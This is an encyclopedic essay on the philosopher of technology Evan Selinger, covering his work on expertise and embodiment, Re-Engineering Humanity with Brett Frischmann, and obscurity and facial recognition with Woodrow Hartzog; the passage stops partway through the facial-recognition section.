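# Evan Selinger, philosopher of technology: career, collaborations and public views

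## Training and early work on expertise and the body, to 2011

Evan Selinger is a philosopher of technology and a professor at the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT) in New York State. He writes about privacy, surveillance and artificial intelligence for newspapers, magazines and academic journals. His early work examined what experts know and how much of that knowledge depends on having a body.

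Selinger's staff page at Rochester Institute of Technology, *Evan Selinger*, lists a BA from Binghamton University, an MA from the University of Memphis and a doctorate from the State University of New York at Stony Brook. He finished the doctorate in 2003 under the philosopher Don Ihde. The entry *Evan M. Selinger, Ph.D* in Academic Tree, a database of who trained whom, gives the dissertation's title as *On expertise: Descriptive and normative problems*. Selinger continued to work on both kinds of problem, asking how experts come to know things and how much authority that knowledge ought to give them.

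According to the biography that Ralon (2011) printed with an interview, Selinger belonged to both Ihde's Technoscience Research Group and Patrick Grim's Group for Logic and Formal Semantics at Stony Brook. In Grim's group, he worked on joining analytic philosophy to artificial life, the simulation of lifelike behaviour on computers. He had therefore spent time around both computer models and phenomenologists before he made his later arguments about machines.

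He was at RIT by the winter of 2005, when he reviewed a book by the Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek in *Towards a Postphenomenology of Artifacts* (2005). By 2011 he was an associate professor there and had held visiting posts at the Danish Research School in Philosophy, the University of Twente in the Netherlands and Cornell's Department of Science and Technology Studies. Ralon also lists him as "Editor" of a book series on the philosophy of engineering and of the Springer journal *Philosophy and Technology*, though the title may not mean he was the journal's editor-in-chief.

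### Ihde and the limits of description

Phenomenology is the philosophical study of experience as it is lived from the first-person point of view. A phenomenologist might describe a walk across an unfamiliar town as the walker experiences it, including the street that looks promising, the growing sense of having gone too far, and the way the legs move without conscious attention. Ihde's approach, postphenomenology, studies how particular technologies shape what people perceive and do. A walker using a phone map watches a blue dot, notices turnings but misses shopfronts, and arrives with little idea of the route. The phone has changed what the walker notices, which is roughly what Ihde means when he calls technologies non-neutral. The map also has no single fixed use, since a courier firm can use it to check on its drivers and a parent can use it to check on a teenager. Ihde calls this openness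 to several uses and meanings multistability.

Rosenberger (2024), a philosopher of technology, calls the approach "a kind of toolkit" and traces part of it to American pragmatism. Practitioners of the approach deny that technology has an essence and that philosophy can supply ultimate foundations for judging it.

In 2006 Selinger edited *Postphenomenology: A Critical Companion to Ihde*, which its publisher, SUNY Press, describes as the first book devoted exclusively to Ihde's work. It was valuable because it brought Ihde's critics together and gave him the last chapter to answer them. A review of the volume, *The multistable ontology of Don Ihde* (2007), credits Ihde with helping to overturn the old view that scientists do the thinking and instruments merely confirm it. Several contributors to the book worried that Ihde rarely judges what he describes at such length, and Robert Scharff found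 his descriptions "strangely apolitical".

Selinger's own chapter partly defended his teacher, Ihde, who had spent years deflating utopian and dystopian stories about technology. Selinger counted this as a contribution to ethics because such stories let moralists condemn harms that do not exist. But he also had doubts, which he turned into two challenges in *Normative Judgment and Technoscience* (Selinger, 2008).

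The first concerns diversity. Ihde admires a world in which cultures mix and produce new practices, and Selinger asks on what grounds. Having given up philosophical foundations, Ihde cannot say that diversity is good in itself, produces the most pleasure, or improves people's characters. Selinger asks what Ihde would say to a traditionalist who dislikes the prospect, and whether his enthusiasm for novelty extends to cluster munitions or to development that strips poor populations of their skills.

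His other challenge, the "threshold problem", is stronger because it uses Ihde's own concept. Selinger works out what has to be true before anyone can put a technology to a new use. The material must be flexible enough, the surrounding practice must leave some freedom, and the people involved must have time and be physically able to use the thing differently. Ihde's favourite examples, such as finding new ways of seeing a drawing that looks like both a duck and a rabbit, or following a device through decades of history, meet all these conditions easily. A factory farm meets hardly any of them, at least in the short run, and imagining alternatives does not help the chickens inside it. Global warming raises a similar difficulty, because it is bad to habitually find every situation ambiguous if disaster really is close.

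Selinger proposed that Ihde could take firm moral positions on a few practices without adopting a general moral theory. This is sensible advice, but somebody still has to decide which practices warrant a firm position, and a thinker who works case by case has no rule for that. Rosenberger later offered a different answer, arguing that many postphenomenologists never meant their approach as a theory of everything, and that it can contribute detailed description to political projects that get their principles elsewhere. This division of labour is reasonable, though it concedes most of Selinger's point.

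### Dreyfus and the driver

The other major figure in Selinger's early work was Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley and a well-known critic of AI. White explains in *Hubert Dreyfus* that Dreyfus's model case of human intelligence was skilful coping, the way people find their way around the everyday world with their bodies. Dreyfus thought philosophers were wrong to begin from deliberation. He was defending embodiment, the dependence of knowledge and skill on having a body that acts in the world.

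Dreyfus and his brother Stuart turned this into a five-stage model of how adults acquire a skill. Learning to drive a car with a manual gearbox illustrates the stages.

1. The novice follows rules that take no experience to apply, such as changing into second gear at ten miles an hour.
2. The advanced beginner starts to use cues that only experience teaches, like the sound of an engine that is racing.
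3. The competent driver now has too many cues to attend to, and so picks a goal and decides what matters for it. Leaving a motorway on a curved slip road, this driver weighs the speed, the surface and the hurry, chooses to slow down, and frets about the choice.
4. The proficient driver feels at once that the car is going too fast for a wet bend, but still has to work out whether to brake or just ease off.
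5. The expert feels the problem and responds to it in one go. The foot lifts, and no decision comes in between.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus used the model to argue against expert systems, programs that engineers built by interviewing specialists and coding their answers as rules. If experts no longer follow rules, then any rules they give the engineers describe what beginners do, and the program will perform like a beginner. *From Socrates to Expert Systems* presents the argument in the context of fifty years of promises that computers would soon be intelligent.

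Selinger wrote his reply with Robert Crease, a philosopher at Stony Brook. In *Dreyfus on expertise*, Selinger and Crease (2002) agreed with Dreyfus that expertise needs describing from the inside, and that sociologists who see only networks and alliances miss why experts deserve any authority at all. But they objected to his assumption that training removes whatever prejudices, ideologies and hidden agendas a person started with, leaving only responsiveness to the situation. They argued that his account shows how society can get in the way of its experts but gives no hint that experts might endanger society. They pointed to actual scientific controversies as counterexamples.

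The problem is hard to see in driving, because a driver's politics rarely affect how they change gear. It is easier to see with a toxicologist who advises a government on how much of a chemical is safe, after a career in the industry that makes it. The toxicologist's judgement may come as instantly as a driver's foot lifts off the pedal. But biases and insights picked up in training feel much the same to the expert, and a purely first-person account has no obvious way to separate them.

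Their second objection was that Dreyfus's model seems to leave out people whose expertise consists in knowing facts and being able to state them, because his experts are people who *do* something. An art historian can be an expert in fresco without being able to paint one. Selinger and Crease called such a person an "expert in x" and used the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between knowing how to do a thing and knowing that something is so. They also thought Dreyfus used the word "expert" too broadly, since people don't ordinarily speak of an expert walker or call everyone who drives to work with ease an expert driver.

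Dreyfus's defenders have a simple reply to the point about words: he uses "expert" as a technical term for anyone who responds intuitively and well, and "professional" will do for people with special training. Their reply about factual knowledge is more interesting, because it uses Ryle's own argument against the people who cite him. Ryle had argued that if every intelligent act required consulting a proposition first, then the consulting, which a person can also do well or badly, would require consulting another proposition, and so on forever. Some know-how must therefore rest on no proposition. For the art historian, knowing which of ten thousand facts bears on the damaged wall in front of her is itself a skill. More radical opponents of intellectualism hold that knowing a fact is a kind of know-how. On either view, the expert in fresco starts to look like one more of Dreyfus's experts,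 whose performance consists of judging and explaining.

That defence mostly succeeds against the second objection but doesn't address the first. If the art historian's sense of relevance is a trained skill, a school's or a dealer's preferences can shape it too, unnoticed. The social criticism also lasted longer. *The Philosophy of Expertise* (2006), which Selinger edited with Crease, covered the wider debate about experts and their authority, and *Three dimensions of expertise* (2013), in a journal issue that Selinger co-edited, again discusses the habit of treating expertise as something that special individuals possess.

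### Collins and the talking sociologist

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science at Cardiff, had spent years among gravitational wave physicists without becoming one, and he claimed to have learned to talk physics with them at their own level. He called this interactional expertise, meaning fluency in the language of a specialist field without the ability to practise it. If a person can become that fluent through talk alone, the body may matter less to expertise than Dreyfus thought.

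In *On interactional expertise*, Selinger and Mix (2004) praised Collins's idea but argued that he had applied it so widely that it no longer distinguished among activists, sociologists, critics, journalists and some science administrators. They also argued that he misunderstood embodiment, and that his sociological outlook made the problem worse. Collins took this charge to be that he treated the body as a sum of separable parts, as if one could remove limbs and senses and see whether language survived.

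The argument culminated in a four-part exchange, *Interactional expertise and embodiment* (Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins, 2007). Selinger granted that Collins's evidence about people who learn a field by talking was valuable, but denied that it established Collins's conclusion, because those people had already learned a language as children with bodies before they met the physicists. He therefore rebuilt the case around the body's role in *first* learning to speak, and challenged Collins to show how a disembodied entity could become fluent in any language.

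Collins conceded that his approach showed slightly less about the irrelevance of the body than he had thought. But he argued that even if everything Selinger said was true, the body that the argument required was a "vestigial thing". He thought the philosophers' division of the world into agents with bodies and entities without them distracted from a question that people could investigate, namely how far the ability to join a society declines as the body becomes more minimal. Dreyfus, who read the exchange before commenting, thought both men had a point but that Collins still missed what bodily engagement adds to full understanding.

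Selinger seems to have won the exchange as stated, since he asked for a demonstration and got none. Collins probably had the better research programme, because how much of a body is needed is a matter of degree, and one can look for cases. Collins held to this line in *Interactional Expertise and Embodiment* (2016), where he found it worth thinking about an agent that is socialised but has no body, but could not imagine a human being who has a body but is not socialised.

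Selinger and Collins disagreed once more in 2008, over what Dreyfus had claimed. In *Collins's incorrect depiction of Dreyfus's critique of artificial intelligence*, Selinger (2008) objected that Collins had mistaken a philosophy of embodiment for a proof against every possible form of AI. Selinger thought this misunderstood how phenomenology bears on empirical science. A description of how people become skilful can show engineers that a given design leaves something out, but not that every possible design must. The chess episode fits Selinger's reading fairly well. Dreyfus became notorious for predicting that computers would not beat grandmasters, but Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, notes that Dreyfus based this on what was then known about programs that search trees of possible moves, and thinks him less wrong than he looks.

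Collins replied the same year in *Response to Selinger on Dreyfus* (2008). He described the dispute as one between embodying, which Dreyfus stressed, and embedding, which he stressed himself, and allowed that the crux might be how much embodying a creature needs for embedding. He also predicted that a machine would need "some means of embedding it in lived social life" to pass a well-designed Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by text alone. He added that nobody had any idea how to do that, though he expected a minimal body to be enough.

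Despite their disagreement, the two men worked together. Academic Tree lists a 2011 article on activist speech and technical judgement that they wrote with Paul Thompson. Selinger published his monograph *Expertise: Philosophical Reflections* the same year.

### What language models did to the argument

Machines can now pass the three-party Turing test, in which a judge chats with a person and a machine at once and then decides which is the person. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego ran this version. The university's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that after five minutes judges picked the language model GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time and LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time. Both models had instructions to play a particular character. Without those instructions the figures fell to 36% and 38%, while judges picked ELIZA, a chatbot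 from the 1960s, 23% of the time. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, gives the results of a fifteen-minute repeat with 205 new participants: 59% for GPT-5, 56% for LLaMa and 17% for ELIZA. Selinger had asked how a disembodied entity could become fluent in any language. In the ordinary sense of "fluent", it can do so by being trained on an enormous quantity of text. Collins was right that a machine would need very little body, but his prediction holds only if training on text counts as embedding in social life.

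Collins wrote in 2024 that language models embed themselves in human language in a far more human-like way than earlier programs did, but lack primary socialisation, the early years in a family when children learn speech and a moral sense together. Collins and Thorne (2026) add in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* that models miss the spoken conversation of closed expert groups. Their example is a professional-looking paper that gravitational wave physicists knew to ignore, for largely unwritten reasons. This is a plausible account of what the training data leave out. But it's a bit too convenient as a defence of the 2008 prediction, because anyone can call a machine embedded once it has passed a test. Collins would need to say in advance which test a half-embedded machine should fail.

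Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish using the imitation game that Collins and his colleagues had developed for studying social groups, with insiders as judges. They expected the model to fail, and they let it write its own instructions. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. Only 2 of the 23 judgements that cited colloquial speech were correct, although it had been the best way to catch human outsiders in earlier games. This result challenges the view that a machine can't pick up local talk from outside.

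The evidence most favorable to Selinger and Dreyfus comes from rock climbing. In *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock* (Segersven and Arminen, 2025), climbers questioned ChatGPT-4, which answered well on several topics but was recognizable as a machine on bodily experience. However, this was a pilot study of an older model, and in the Finnish games, questions about physical situation and the senses gave judges no advantage. That result is weak too, because only 14 of the 178 rounds depended on such questions. A climbers' test with a current model would provide better evidence than either study.

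A better reply for Selinger is that the models learned from sentences written by people with bodies. His 2007 argument was about how language begins, and nobody has shown that a world of disembodied entities could start a language. Dreyfus's point about full understanding also still stands, since a test that measures only talk cannot settle it. But the challenge Selinger put to Collins weakens both replies, because it was about becoming fluent and made no exception for an entity that learned from others, as every child does. In his later writing on chatbots, Selinger worries less about whether they are fluent than about what their fluency leads people to believe.

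## The turn to public writing and the book with Brett Frischmann, 2008 to 2018

Around 2008, Selinger's list of papers on PhilArchive, an online philosophy archive, begins to include articles on loans, mobile phones, organ donation and fisheries alongside those on Ihde and expertise. The first of these, *Does Microcredit "Empower"?* (2008), concerns the Grameen Bank, which lends small sums to poor people in Bangladesh, many of them women. Commentators were arguing over whether borrowing empowered or disempowered the women. Selinger thought this choice too crude, since the same arrangement can make a borrower more independent in one way and more dependent in another. A year later he made a similar argument about mobile phones in Bangladesh, where economic measures of success could hide what people had given up. Much of his later work also looks for overlooked drawbacks in things presented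 as beneficial.

### Nudges and shared resources

*Nudge*, by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, gave Selinger a larger target. By the definition quoted in *What Is a Nudge?*, a nudge is a way of presenting a choice that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing anyone's economic incentives. It must also be easy and cheap to avoid. Putting fruit at eye level counts as a nudge, but banning junk food does not. Thaler and Sunstein call the people who arrange choices in this way "choice architects".

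In *Competence and trust in choice architecture*, Selinger and Powys Whyte (2010) objected that nobody had said what a choice architect needs to know. Nudges should steer people towards what is good for them by their own judgment, so the designer has to predict how people will interpret the prompt. But people with different identities, in different situations, see different meanings in the same prompt, which the paper calls semantic variance. A letter saying that the neighbours use less electricity may seem like a friendly tip to one household and a telling-off to another. Selinger and Powys Whyte argued that unless designers can foresee such differences, the public has no general reason to trust them.

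This objection is narrower than the usual complaint that nudges manipulate people, and good intentions don't answer it. Testing a nudge before using it helps, though the average response in a trial can hide a minority who took offence. Selinger and Whyte suggested that choice architects could learn to handle semantic variance if their approach made room for insights from science studies and the philosophy of technology.

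Whyte, Selinger and two colleagues applied the point to organ donation in *Nudge, Nudge or Shove, Shove* (2012). Thaler and Sunstein favoured mandated choice, which requires everyone to say yes or no. Whyte and his co-authors thought this ignored how the perceived meaning of a nudge affects people's response to it. They preferred presumed consent, with the right to opt out and a veto for the immediate family. That is itself a strong nudge, because people tend to stay with the default, so Selinger was never against nudges as such. He and Whyte also worried that people used the word too loosely, and *Is There a Right Way to Nudge?* identifies policies mistakenly called nudges, as well as borderline cases.

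His other applied project in these years, on sustainability ethics, received about $399,000 from the US National Science Foundation. In *An experiential, game-theoretic pedagogy for sustainability ethics* (2013), Selinger and his colleagues argued that professional ethics courses train the wrong skills for problems like climate change. They said students need to practise reasoning in groups more than they need rules, and proposed teaching through games because ordinary ethics courses favour abstraction and reflection over experience.

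*Intergroup Cooperation in Common Pool Resource Dilemmas* (2015), a later paper from the same group of researchers, describes the problem such games deal with. When several countries share a fishery, standard economic theory predicts that self-interested users will ruin it unless an outsider enforces an agreement or somebody can divide it into private property. Evolutionary biology is more hopeful about cooperation, but mostly within groups that discriminate against outsiders, so it offers little hope for a fishery shared between countries. Selinger's book with Frischmann applies the same dilemma to human habits.

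### Writing for newspapers

By then Selinger was also writing for a general audience. The first of the popular essays that fed into the book were two pieces for the Huffington Post in September 2012, one about impatience and the other about handing moral decisions over to technology. Over the next four years he wrote for Wired, Forbes, Salon, the BBC, the Christian Science Monitor, the Guardian and the Los Angeles Review of Books. Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT) also lists The New York Times, The Washington Post, The Atlantic and many others, and describes him as a contributing writer at The Boston Globe. In 2021 he began Open Dialogue, a series of conversations with journalists, academics and people in industry on Medium's OneZero platform. RIT's *Selinger launches series on 'Medium'* (2021) highlights a conversation with Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad, an RIT graduate, about AI in healthcare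 and the place of the humanities in research.

Selinger's staff page says he writes for the public because he wants critical discussion beyond academic circles, which it calls "necessary yet narrow". He gave a longer explanation with D. E. Wittkower and Lucinda Rush in *Public Philosophy of Technology* (2013). They reviewed the main theories in the field, including Ihde's and Verbeek's, and found that each either supports intervention in public life or directly calls for it. The philosophers who held these theories had mostly not intervened themselves. One of the paper's three proposals for reform was that journals should reprint public essays after peer review, which would presumably help young academics whose departments don't count newspaper articles as work.

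*Automating Walking Is the First Step to a Dystopian Nightmare*, an essay for Wired UK in May 2015, was among those that went into *Re-Engineering Humanity* (Frischmann and Selinger, 2018), which discusses its case at length. Max Pfeiffer, a researcher at the University of Hanover, had steered students through a park by stimulating a muscle in their legs with electric current, so that they turned left or right without deciding to. The treatment is typical of Selinger's method. He begins with a real device and grants its benefits, since firefighters could find the danger zone faster and a confused elderly person could get home. He then asks what people would do with the attention they saved. Most of Pfeiffer's volunteers had told him they wanted to check their email, and if everyone can answer email on a walk, employers will soon expect it. Finally, Selinger takes the reasoning further than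 its supporters would like. If walking is a burden to minimize, then so are chewing and shaving, and perhaps an app could raise a person's cheeks whenever a smile was appropriate. He leaves readers to decide where to stop and why.

The same chapter lists six risks of handing a task to somebody or something else, and they apply equally to apps that write. If an app composes a birthday message, the sender makes less effort, has less control over the result and deserves less of the credit or blame. The sender also understands less about where the words came from, feels more detached, and may eventually find it hard to write a message unaided. The list is useful, but it doesn't show how much each risk matters, which depends on whether the task is worth doing oneself. An executive who dictates a rough idea to a secretary runs most of the same risks, and few people would call that a moral problem.

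### How small steps add up

Brett Frischmann, a law professor at Villanova University, had worked on infrastructure and shared resources before the book. He contributed the idea of reversing the Turing test, from his 2014 paper *Human-focused Turing tests*. Selinger drew on his essays on outsourcing and an old dispute with the philosopher Andy Clark about whether people are natural cyborgs.

Selinger and Frischmann use their central term, techno-social engineering, to describe how technologies and social forces together shape people's thoughts, perceptions and actions. They chose "engineering" because engineers use tools to reach chosen ends, and because the word suggests a comparison between designing a place and designing the people in it. Selinger told TeachPrivacy in an interview that they wrote about human beings instead of consumers or users because "human beings" was the broadest term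 for everyone affected. They wanted to connect satnavs, fitness trackers, fake news and online contracts, which he thinks have more in common than people notice.

Frischmann and Selinger base their account of how harm builds up on Garrett Hardin's tragedy of the commons. Each herder gains by adding a sheep to the shared pasture and bears only a fraction of the damage, so each addition makes sense for the herder, but together they ruin the pasture. Frischmann and Selinger think people are damaging their own capacities in a similar way, through purchases and clicks that are each sensible on their own. They call this humanity's techno-social dilemma.

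Their best example comes from a school. One of the authors had a son in first grade who came home delighted that he had been picked to wear an activity watch. A letter then asked that the children keep the watches on for about nine days, including in bed and in the shower. The scheme had a federal grant and a decent purpose, reducing obesity, and nearly every family took part. The father wrote to the superintendent and called it a child surveillance program, a phrase nobody had used before. People were briefly alarmed, then agreed that better disclosure and consent forms would fix the problem. He thought they had missed the main harm, which was that the watches might teach a generation of children to find constant monitoring normal. Opting out was also hard, because a parent had to disappoint a proud six-year-old and then argue with the school. Selinger had once recommended a default for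 organ donors, but the school's default put much more pressure on people to accept it.

Thaler calls this kind of worry "slope-mongering" and says that people should judge each proposal on its merits instead of imagining where it might lead. Frischmann and Selinger reply that a slippery slope argument is respectable if it names a plausible mechanism for each slide and explains why the mechanism deserves attention. Their example is the satnav. Drivers got used to a device that always tracked their location, which made it easier to sell them phone apps that share their location with friends. Such apps would probably have met more resistance if they had come first.

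Logically, that is a fair answer to Thaler. It also sets a standard the authors must meet themselves, and habituation, the mechanism they rely on most, is hard to observe.

### The "I agree" button

Frischmann and Selinger's main example is the online contract. Someone setting up a smart television reaches a privacy policy with "1/50" at the bottom of the screen. The language is legal, the company will not negotiate, and the television won't do much until the owner presses a button, so the owner presses it. Frischmann and Selinger insist that this is perfectly rational. They object that contract law and interface design have together produced a setting where the rational thing to do is respond to a prompt without thinking, and that this setting has spread from websites to phones to televisions.

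They compare it with the methods of Frederick Taylor, who timed factory workers with a stopwatch and reorganised their jobs around the fastest way of doing each task. Web designers also measure users' clicks, eye movements and time, and they try to reduce the time each task takes. Frischmann and Selinger found no study of the agreement button itself, but they hypothesise that general design research shaped it. Courts have set some limits. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), a US appeals court ruled against a company that had put its licence terms below the download button, where users had to scroll down to see them. Designers responded by making the notice conspicuous, but they are not required to make it readable.

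Frischmann and Selinger argue that these contracts would be harmful even if every term were fair, because people who click all day may lose the habit of deliberating. Most other critics object to the terms themselves. A reviewer chose this chapter for the contracts section of Jotwell, a journal in which legal scholars recommend new work, although the book covers a wider subject.

The authors respond convincingly to the objection that people never read their mortgages either. They argue that borrowers skip the small print but do think about the price, whereas online the price appears to be zero and people give up data and legal rights instead. They are less convincing against someone who claims to have decided long ago to trust the courts and journalists to catch the worst terms, and now just clicks. They ask when this decision took place, and note that people usually can't remember. But few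 people remember deciding to trust the engineers who build bridges either, and nobody takes that as evidence that bridges have conditioned them.

If clicking is a sensible policy, people should slow down when the terms are short and the stakes are obvious, whereas if it's a conditioned response, they should click anyway. The book mentions a finding from privacy and security research that it takes quite large obstacles to make people stop even for a security warning. That fits conditioning, but people who have seen many false alarms might behave the same way.

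### Turning the Turing test round

IEET's *Reverse Turing Tests* explains how Frischmann looked at the Turing test from the human side. Most people picture machines approaching the line between them and humans, but a changing environment could also push humans towards it.

The reversed test has two steps. An observer first asks whether people in some setting behave so much like simple machines that a machine could replace them with no significant loss. A positive result is only a warning, and the observer must then judge whether the setting harms the people in it. The authors consider four abilities: arithmetic, producing random numbers, rationality and common sense. They give little weight to the first two, because being good at arithmetic doesn't make anyone less human.

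Frischmann and Selinger give the example of a journalist who rang American Express in 2014 and became convinced that the agent, a person in India, was a computer. The journalist put the mistake down to unfamiliar English, while Frischmann and Selinger suspect that the call centre's scripts contributed. If they are right, the call centre gets its yellow light. But the agent presumably hung up and talked to colleagues like anybody else. Frischmann and Selinger distinguish between places where people *are* indistinguishable from machines and places where they *become* so, and nearly everything alarming in the book depends on people becoming so. A test of how someone behaves inside the call centre can't show that, because it would also require observing the agent outside work.

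Language models have created another difficulty, because judges in Turing's original test now often mistake them for people. If humans are compared with whatever machines can currently do, the line has moved a long way towards humans without anyone becoming duller. A later chapter, *Why a Commitment to Pluralism Should Limit How Humanity Is Reengineered*, explains that Frischmann and Selinger's "simple machine" is an idealised baseline and that other baselines, such as other species, are possible. This avoids the difficulty but makes their test less like Turing's, which used real machines and judges.

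Frischmann and Selinger conclude by defending two freedoms. The freedom to be off is freedom from conditioning and control that other people have engineered. The smart television illustrates the problem, since an owner who refuses the terms can't use it. The second, freedom from engineered determinism, is harder to define. Engineered determinism is the belief that, with enough data and confidence in its tools, a society can build a perfectly optimised world that runs predictably. Frischmann and Selinger respond by defending free will, which they define as a person's practical ability to reflect on and settle their beliefs, preferences, values and intentions. They don't try to prove that free will exists, but propose a wager, which is to live and organise society as if it does.

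Frischmann and Selinger argue that a world could make everybody content and still be bad. They borrow the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which could simulate any life its user wanted. Nozick asked whether people would plug in. Frischmann and Selinger reply that phones and networked homes have made plugging in almost a practical necessity, so the freedom to be off requires more than a switch on every device.

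### Reception

General reviewers received the book well. John Naughton named it one of The Observer's best books of 2018, and the novelist Zadie Smith told The Wall Street Journal it was among her favourite reads of 2019. LSE Business Review's reviewer praised it for making the creep of technology seem less natural and less benevolent, but wondered whether its humanism was the best way forward. In *Engineers vs. Re-engineering*, published in Linux Journal, Doc Searls treated the freedom to be off as a challenge to engineers.

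Riggio (2018), in *Humanity's Halting Problem*, was more critical, admiring the description of clicking but finding the remedies inadequate. Frischmann and Selinger suggest adding speed bumps to online agreements, replacing the separate agreement for every app with a general one between each person and the large internet companies, and ending the benefits that third parties get from these contracts. Riggio expected users to find ways around the speed bumps. The third proposal would outlaw data mining, and with it the business models of Google and Facebook. The book gives the last two proposals only a few pages, and Riggio wanted a whole book on them, cheerfully admitting that this meant faulting Frischmann and Selinger for not having written Marx's *Capital*.

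Riggio's more damaging criticism is that the image of a slippery slope hides who is acting and who profits. Riggio would rather talk about companies that build paths of least resistance to make money. Frischmann and Selinger attribute the slide to a general drive for efficiency and easy happiness, which they compare to gravity, but this doesn't identify anyone responsible. They spread the blame because they think people also "leash" themselves by buying the devices and accepting the terms. And companies aren't behind everything. The leg-steering experiment, which Riggio describes as a Silicon Valley product proposal, came from a German university. Still, Riggio's version is more helpful to a reader who wants to know whom to regulate.

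### Have tools always done this?

Two objections go beyond the book's remedies. One is that tools have always shaped people, so there is nothing new to worry about. In an interview with The Economist, which Stanford CIS reproduces, Frischmann agreed that civilisations have re-engineered humanity for millennia. The book has a chapter on how tools shape people, which describes how clocks led people to eat at noon instead of when they were hungry. But Frischmann thinks the combination of networked digital technology and sophisticated social engineering is new.

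Andy Clark makes the objection in its best form. He and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that tools can literally be part of a person's mind, using the example of Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who relies on a notebook as other people rely on memory. Clark concludes that merging with our tools is what humans do, and that people will keep the gentle, indirect control over their lives that they have always had. Frischmann and Selinger grant for the sake of argument that Otto's notebook is part of his mind, but point out that a phone, unlike the notebook, is designed to give other people access and control. A navigation app, for instance, may serve its makers' purposes as well as the driver's. One of them noticed his app sending him on longer routes through empty early-morning streets and, after asking some taxi drivers, concluded that it was probably using him to collect traffic data.

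This reply is good, but it addresses only half of the book's complaint. It explains that a networked map is more worrying than a paper one because somebody else controls it. It doesn't address the loss of skill, which a satnav with no connection to any company would cause just as surely. People have long accepted such losses from new tools, as when they gave up fishing with spears. Frischmann and Selinger's case about power is much stronger than their case about skill.

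The other objection is that there is little evidence of lasting change in people, and Frischmann and Selinger mostly agree. They label their untested claims in the contracts chapter "Empirical Query" and invite others to investigate. They also say somebody needs to test whether students who wear trackers at college will accept more surveillance later. The evidence they cite concerns narrower skills. Some studies found that students understand more when they take notes by hand, and London taxi drivers' brains change as they learn the streets. Neither finding shows whether a habit of clicking spreads to the rest of life.

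They deny that these gaps are a weakness, arguing that good theory helps researchers know what to look for. That's reasonable for a book meant to start a conversation, but it fits poorly with warnings that humanity itself is at risk. Selinger seems to have felt the need for more evidence. In *Normalizing Surveillance* (2021), he and Hyo Joo Rhee urged privacy scholars and activists to make better use of supporting evidence.

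The school in Frischmann and Selinger's own story could have supplied some evidence. According to the letter, it picked the children at random, as a researcher would have. A few years later, somebody could have asked the children who wore the watches, and those who didn't, how they would feel about an employer tracking them. Nine days is a short time to change anyone's attitudes, so finding no difference would have proved little, but a difference would have been the best evidence in the book.

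## Privacy and facial recognition: the work with Woodrow Hartzog, 2013 to 2022

Frischmann and Selinger's book is strongest on who controls a networked tool and what they can learn from it. Selinger had been working on those questions since 2013 with Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor. In *The Case for Online Obscurity*, Hartzog and Frederic Stutzman had already argued that internet users protect their privacy largely by being hard to find, and that courts had mostly ignored this. Selinger and Hartzog took up the idea in *The Atlantic* in January 2013, the week Facebook announced a new search tool.

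### Public but hard to find

Obscurity is the protection people have when information about them is hard to find or understand. Suppose a nurse joins a street protest. Hundreds of strangers see her face and a few photograph it, but hardly any of them know her name. A police officer who wanted to identify her could take a photograph round the local hospitals until somebody recognised her. That might take a day, so the officer will do it for a suspect but not for every protester.

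In *Surveillance as Loss of Obscurity* (2015), Hartzog and Selinger built their theory on this sort of calculation. If finding something out takes effort or money, only people who want it badly will bother. Obscurity therefore comes in degrees and guarantees nothing. By Hartzog and Stutzman's account, online information is obscure unless a stranger can find it by searching, get access to it, tell whom it concerns and make sense of it. The nurse's picture may be on a public website with her placard legible, but she is still fairly safe as long as nobody can attach a name to the picture.

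US courts have often treated privacy as secrecy, so that a person who goes out in public gives it up. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Supreme Court held that drivers on public roads can't expect privacy in their movements, because anyone could watch them. Hartzog and Selinger preferred a 1989 ruling that let the government withhold people's compiled criminal records, even though a determined searcher could find the same facts in courthouse files. The Court called this difficulty of finding information "practical obscurity", but later judges gave the idea little weight.

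The nurse also has little control over who looks at her or takes her picture, and control is the idea of privacy behind settings menus and consent forms. Facebook's new tool, Graph Search, showed that control can offer little protection. Facebook stressed that people could search only for what they were already allowed to see. In *Obscurity*, Hartzog and Selinger (2013) accepted this but thought it missed the point. Someone who never posts about politics may have "liked" dozens of friends' political posts, and a future version of the search could gather these into a profile without changing any settings. Users can't guard against searches they can't foresee. The searcher could also be an individual rather than a government or company. In *Big Data in Small Hands*, Hartzog and Selinger (2013) imagined a parent using location data from a child's friends to work out whether the child was gay.

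Hartzog and Selinger listed several critics of the idea in 2015. Anita Allen thought search engines would soon end practical obscurity. Brian Wassom doubted that anyone could enforce it in a country that forbids restrictions on speech. Heidi Reamer Anderson argued that its defenders exaggerate the harms of exposure and neglect the benefits. Her point is the hardest of these to answer, because the crowd that hides the nurse also hides a man who throws a bottle. Hartzog and Selinger offered obscurity mainly as a description of what people lose under surveillance, and left society to decide how much of it people need. This makes the concept useful to people who disagree about privacy, but it also means the concept can't justify a ban without further argument.

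### Putting names to a crowd

In August 2018, Hartzog and Selinger's *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression* called for a complete ban on the technology. This went further than the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and nearly 70 other groups, which had already asked Amazon to stop selling facial recognition to the government and wanted Congress to suspend official use. Hartzog and Selinger compared the technology to the Trojan horse, because people would accept it to sort their photos and avoid having to remember passwords, and would end up with an instrument of authoritarian control.

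Facial recognition software eliminates the officer's day of work by comparing each face in the protest footage with named photographs and returning likely matches. The officer can then try to identify everyone in the crowd, even years later if the footage survives.

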